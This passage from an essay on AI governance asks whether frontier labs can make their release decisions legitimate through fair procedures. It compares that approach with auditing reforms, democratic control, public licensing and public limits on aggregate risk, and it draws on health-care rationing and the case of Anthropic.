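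Capture would be a greater danger than in most industries because there are so few labs. If a private regulator had two labs as clients and one left for a more lenient competitor, it would lose perhaps half its income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies similarly depended on the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. SB 813, a related bill that California's legislature considered in 2025, would have given developers certified by a private body some protection in lawsuits. That would have made certification more valuable and so given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

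Governments can reduce this danger by changing who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

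The same changes would work for auditors of frontier labs or for private regulators, and they would answer Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can dismiss METR. They would work best where a second inspector can repeat the measurement, for example by comparing a lab's compute log with its chips or checking whether its filters are on. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a model is unlikely to escape control, so the lab should have to publish both opinions.

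## Can a fair process make a private company's decision legitimate?

An auditor can confirm that a lab followed its own process, but not that the lab had the right to make the decision. A professor's fair list of transplant priorities wouldn't bind a hospital just because the professor published reasons and heard appeals. Similarly, a lab could meet all four of Daniels and Sabin's conditions and still have no authority over people who never signed up with it or agreed to bear its risks.

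### Procedure without authority

*From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on digital health, uses a criminal trial to explain legitimacy under accountability for reasonableness. The article points out that people can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate even if they believe it is wrong. But the court had jurisdiction before the trial began. If private citizens tried their neighbour under equally careful rules, their verdict would bind nobody. Authority can also exist without good procedure. Legislatures pass laws after bargaining that would fail the relevance condition, but most people still regard those laws as binding because voters chose the legislators.

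Organisations that ration health care already have some claim to decide. Members of an American health plan, or their employers, signed a contract, and the members draw on a shared fund when they are ill. Their consent is limited because many can't switch plans, but the plan decides only what it will buy for them. NICE has a mandate from Parliament. But the nurse in Peru has no contract with an American lab and no vote in the country that regulates it.

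Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) explain in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* that Daniels thought members of the public on a panel couldn't make its decisions legitimate by representing other people, because nobody had elected them and nobody could recall them. The same objection applies to a lab's executives, whom the public didn't elect. A lab can't solve this problem by choosing a fair procedure, because people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair, as Charlton and DiStefano note, and the lab would be choosing it for everyone else.

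Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar objection against Anthropic. Karpf thought Amodei's worries about AI were genuine, but that it was a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. Amodei had compared Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because governments require them.

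### Someone has to decide

Daniels and Sabin had to answer this objection from the start, since nobody elected American insurers. They argued that someone has to set limits. The philosopher Leonard Fleck relies on the same premise, which a review of his book *Just Caring* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as the claim that rationing is unavoidable in every health system. An insurer that refused to choose would still ration care, by making people wait or running out of money. Daniels and Sabin also argued that published reasons inform a wider democratic debate, so that the public can learn from private decisions and eventually overrule them.

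The first part depends on a scarcity that insurers didn't create. Somebody would have to decide which patients get expensive drugs even if every insurer closed, whereas a lab has to decide whether to release a new model only if it chooses to train one.

Labs answer that other companies would build such models anyway. Amodei argues that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, though he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to check the net effect. Even if Amodei is right, being useful does not by itself give a company authority.

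Necessity might give a lab a more limited permission. Someone who finds an injured stranger on a mountain may set their broken leg without consent, because no doctor is there. That permission covers only what the injury requires and ends when the ambulance arrives. Someone who helped cause the fall would also find it harder to invoke. A lab in this position could justify securing its models, studying their dangers and helping hospitals repair their software. It would have more trouble justifying a much more capable model whose main purpose was to keep its lead.

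The insurers' argument therefore applies better to some of a lab's decisions than to others. Once a dangerous model exists, someone has to decide whether to guard it, delete it or let people use it. A lab also has to do something with the chips it already owns, even if it leaves them idle. Training the next model is different because the lab could choose not to. Amodei accepts this in principle, writing that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, though Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

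One practical argument for letting labs decide for now is that legislation is slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares Congress to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree creature, because Congress can take several years to act and AI may change completely in that time. Some people outside the industry also want the labs to act first. The signatories of a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked all frontier labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, with independent verification. They added that this wouldn't replace government action. A lab that uses slow legislation to justify deciding for itself should therefore help legislators catch up, and should hand over the decision when they do.

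Published reasons can help legislatures regulate AI labs, since a legislature can't regulate a danger it doesn't know about. This is the part of Daniels and Sabin's case that carries over best. However, public debate can correct a bad decision only if people survive the consequences and have some influence over the lab. A nurse in Peru may read a lab's reasons and find them terrible, yet have no representative who can do anything about the decision.

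Accepting a lab's decision as legitimate also differs from accepting a health plan's. A patient who accepts a plan's refusal has a reason to stop demanding that the plan pay. The nurse isn't asking a lab for anything, so for her, accepting its decision would mean not trying to stop it, for instance by supporting a treaty or a lawsuit. A careful process gives her some reason to prefer that lab to a careless one, but no reason to stop asking for a public authority that could overrule both.

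### Other standards of legitimacy

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) starts with a bank whose software rejects a loan application. The bank is accountable if it must justify the decision and may face a sanction when the justification is inadequate. If the bank sets the standard for an adequate justification, its explanation may become a "rubber stamp", but if the applicant sets it, anyone can defeat an accurate and careful decision by rejecting the science behind it. Binns proposes public reason, which requires the bank to justify the system by standards that all reasonable people could accept.

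Binns's standard is close to the relevance condition and faces the same disputes about who counts as reasonable. Binns mainly adds that the standard also covers evidence. A lab would have to show that reasonable people could trust both its way of estimating risk and its moral reasons for accepting that risk. Binns thinks the justification may fail by default if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results.

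Binns allows that private companies may face looser standards than elected governments. That makes sense for a dating service, whose users can leave, but much less for a lab whose mistake could shut down a hospital on another continent. Binns presents public reason as a complement to law, since legislators can't foresee everything a system will do. Public reason improves a company's reasons for a decision but doesn't justify its authority to make that decision.

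In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects that Binns treats citizens as recipients of justifications who take no active part in judging them. Pamuk wants officials to justify a whole system, including its purpose and who gains and loses from it, by standards that citizens settle through politics. Those standards may be controversial or partisan, but the justification must go to a forum, such as a legislature or a public hearing, that can impose consequences.

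Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that the British government used to predict A-level grades after the 2020 exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. These grades largely determine university places. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. The algorithm had proper authorisation and, in Pamuk's view, broke no law. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep each year's results similar. People protested once they could connect those aims with the results. Two senior officials left their posts, and the government abandoned the algorithm's grades.

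Pamuk was writing about governments, and the argument doesn't transfer easily to companies. Citizens can demand an account from officials because officials act in their name. A lab acts for its owners, so a legislature would first have to make it answerable to the public. Pamuk also describes accountability as coming after a decision, and says that a fully democratic approach would need public input at the design stage too. The A-level students could get their grades corrected afterward, but a model might cause irreversible harm, which makes input at the design stage more important.

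Supporters of democratic control want the public to have that input. Bogiatzis-Gibbons's *Beyond Individual Accountability* distinguishes weak democratic control from strong. Weak control covers only a government's own use of AI, which must be transparent, follow the law and answer to a supervisor independent of the executive. Strong control also covers private systems and lets the public decide whether anyone should use AI for a given purpose at all.

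*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) gives a reason to let people share in decisions that affect them, even if this doesn't improve the decisions. It draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom people are dominated when others set the conditions of their lives and they have no comparable influence in return. A benevolent lab could still dominate the nurse in this sense, even if it gave better reasons for its decision. Giving the nurse a share in the decision might change that.

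Bogiatzis-Gibbons considers several objections to democratic control. Democratic control might slow innovation, but the public needn't guide every technical choice, and societies have restricted other technologies without giving up progress. Ordinary citizens lack expertise, but they can hear from experts who disagree with each other. Some libertarians would say that a company may do as it likes with its property. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that the owner's claim isn't absolute, because AI systems often include other people's work, open-source software and publicly funded research. That reply seems unnecessary for dangerous models, since owning something doesn't include a right to endanger other people with it.

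Two other objections are harder to answer. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that participation takes time and money, which the most vulnerable people often lack. Citizens can also choose badly. Hutton Ferris and Kniess cite a public consultation in Oregon that ranked vasectomies above hip replacements, and they found no evidence that citizens' assemblies reliably improve decisions. They estimate that a panel of 10 to 25 people meeting over several weekends costs £30,000 to £100,000. Anthropic spends £100,000 on computing in about two minutes, so a lab could at least afford to pay people for their time.

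Democratic control also usually stops at national borders. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that states are very unlikely to give votes to non-citizens. An American assembly could give a lab more authority over Americans, but the lab's authority over Peruvians would remain doubtful.

Public licensing would make democratic control routine. A lab would have to show a public body that a model was safe enough and get its permission before training or releasing any model above a set level. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Licensing could also protect labs. LawAI, a research group on AI law, criticised the US government for relying on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process.

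Licensing has its own weaknesses. It can protect established companies from new competitors, and Karpf suspects Anthropic of wanting regulation that does so. The licensing authority also has to be able to evaluate a model before it can sensibly refuse to license one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposals for regulation for listing obligations but leaving out the steps that would have to come first.

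Most of these standards are compatible with accountability for reasonableness, though some would change who has the last word.

| Standard | Who has the last word | What remains of accountability for reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Public reason | The lab, unless a sanction follows | All of it, with a stricter relevance condition |
| Politically determined standards | A public forum that can impose sanctions | Publicity and appeals, while politics settles which reasons count |
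| Weak democratic control | Elected government, for its own use of AI | All of it at private labs |
| Strong democratic control | The public, including on whether to build | A process for decisions that the public leaves to labs |
| Public licensing | The licensing authority | A process for preparing the lab's case, and another for the authority itself |

Only strong democratic control would entirely replace accountability for reasonableness, and then only for the decision whether to build. Licensing seems the most useful addition, because it gives a lab the prior authority it lacks and still leaves many decisions to be made through a fair process.

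### Would the framework just make labs look respectable?

A lab could set a release date for commercial reasons and then write a thoughtful explanation. Outsiders could not tell from the document whether the reasons in it had guided the decision. Even a sincere process is a concern, because it might persuade legislators that regulation could wait.

Some evidence suggests that taking part in a decision makes people think better of it, even when their participation doesn't change it. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of small groups. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and alter the result did, even though 80 percent of the groups left it unchanged. People may have discovered that no better division was available, in which case their approval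 was well founded. But a company could also use a discussion to win approval for something it never intended to change. Most of the people a lab consults would also lack the power these participants had to change the result.

Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, calls a related practice "democracy washing". Companies use "democratizing AI" to mean giving more people access, involving more people in development, or giving the public a say in governance. A lab can offer everyone a chatbot and call this democratic, even though nobody outside the lab has gained any influence over its decisions. Hutton Ferris and Kniess write that people often find consultation manipulative when officials praise participation but leave very little open to change.

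The charge is a good reason to distrust a lab's description of its own process, but a weaker reason to abandon the process, since a lab without one would still release models and critics would have less to use against it. Much depends on whether outsiders can tell a fair process from one that the lab only describes as fair.

Reversed decisions are one sign that a review is more than a formality, especially when the reversals cost the lab money. Appeals against NICE's decisions, for example, succeed often enough that they are hard to dismiss as show. A few approvals in a row are only weak evidence that a panel approves everything. If one release in five ought to change after review, a panel that caught every such case would still approve ten in a row without changes about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10), and twenty in a row about 1 percent of the time. Labs release few major models, so outsiders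 should also count smaller changes, such as a narrower group of users or a later release date.

Another sign is that a lab sticks to its earlier reasons even when they rule out something it now wants to do. If a lab withholds a model because the model can break into well-protected networks, it should withhold the next model with the same ability or name a relevant difference. Outsiders can check this most easily if the lab gives its criteria to an independent reviewer before testing starts. Karpf predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way, and a lab could prove such a critic wrong by keeping an inconvenient rule.

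Sacrifices are harder to fake than explanations. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and that some launches had slipped. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of its most senior capabilities staff. These are substantial sacrifices for a company in a close race.

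Restraint can also benefit a company financially. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement, or they may have thought caution would prevent an expensive accident. The delay may still have cost the company money, but the rise shows that outsiders shouldn't assume every announced delay is a sacrifice.

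More importantly, Anthropic's management chose to accept these costs. That is good evidence that the company takes the risks seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone affected by its decisions could have forced it to accept them. A delay that an appeal panel or outside reviewer brought about despite management's opposition would be better evidence of accountability.

A lab's records should also include decisions not to train a model. If every review begins after the lab has spent heavily on training, the only remaining questions are when and how to release the model.

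### Risks that no procedure could license

Some risks may be too large for a private company to approve through any process. Rid reads Daniels as limiting fair processes to choices among options that justice permits. A lab would have no right to accept a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, even if it deliberated impeccably.

It is difficult to say where that range begins. The world has about 8 billion people, so a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 8 million deaths on average. About 60 million people die each year, mostly from disease. Someone who believed a new model would bring cures for most diseases a year sooner might accept that risk, because the cures would save several times as many people as the risk would kill on average. Others would refuse, because extinction would also prevent all future generations, or because they believe nobody may gamble with other people's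 lives in this way. Both positions seem reasonable.

A 10 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die from all causes in thirteen years. Hardly any benefit from having a model slightly sooner could justify that risk, particularly if waiting would make the model safer. A vote in the lab's favour wouldn't justify it either, because the people who voted no would die too. People can therefore agree that some risks are too high even if they disagree about the exact limit. Similarly, drivers disagree about speed limits, but few want each driver to set their own.

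Another reason for a public authority to set the limit is that risks from different labs add up. Lindmoor, the fictional lab, accepted at most a 0.5 percent chance of a major attack on hospitals, power or water. If labs make ten such releases in a year, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9 percent. Every lab would have kept to its own limit, but nobody would have decided that 4.9 percent was acceptable. Keeping the total at 1 percent would require a limit of about 0.1 percent per release, which no lab can impose on the others.

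An authority would struggle to enforce a limit stated only as a probability, because the estimates depend heavily on judgement, but it could add rules that are easier to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Amodei's proposals for Congress include a legal speed limit on using new models to improve later ones. Parekh notes that the waiting period he proposes for the law is 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. The difference is understandable, since a law would also slow Anthropic's rivals, but it shows how much less a company may be willing to do alone.

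The authority would have to explain its limit as well. Elections give a legislature standing with its own citizens, but not with the nurse, so the authority would owe her reasons that don't depend on her being American. British ministers had the power to change NICE's range, but patients could still object to their reasons, and the same could happen here. An international agreement on the limit would be better, because it could give the nurse's government a say.

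Accountability for reasonableness would still apply within a publicly set risk limit. A lab would have to justify any risk below the limit by its benefits, decide who gets access first, and explain how much computing power goes to safety. Lindmoor's release record could stay almost the same, except that someone other than Lindmoor would have chosen the 0.5 percent figure.

A limit on the total risk would also make deployment more like health care rationing. At present, one lab's release doesn't use up anything that another lab needs. If the authority allowed a total risk of only 1 percent a year across all labs, a release that used half of it would leave less for everyone else. The authority might then have to choose between a model that finds security flaws in hospital software and one that speeds up research on a rare disease. The people who would have benefited from the rejected model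 could point to a specific claim that the authority had turned down, and ask what it had approved instead.
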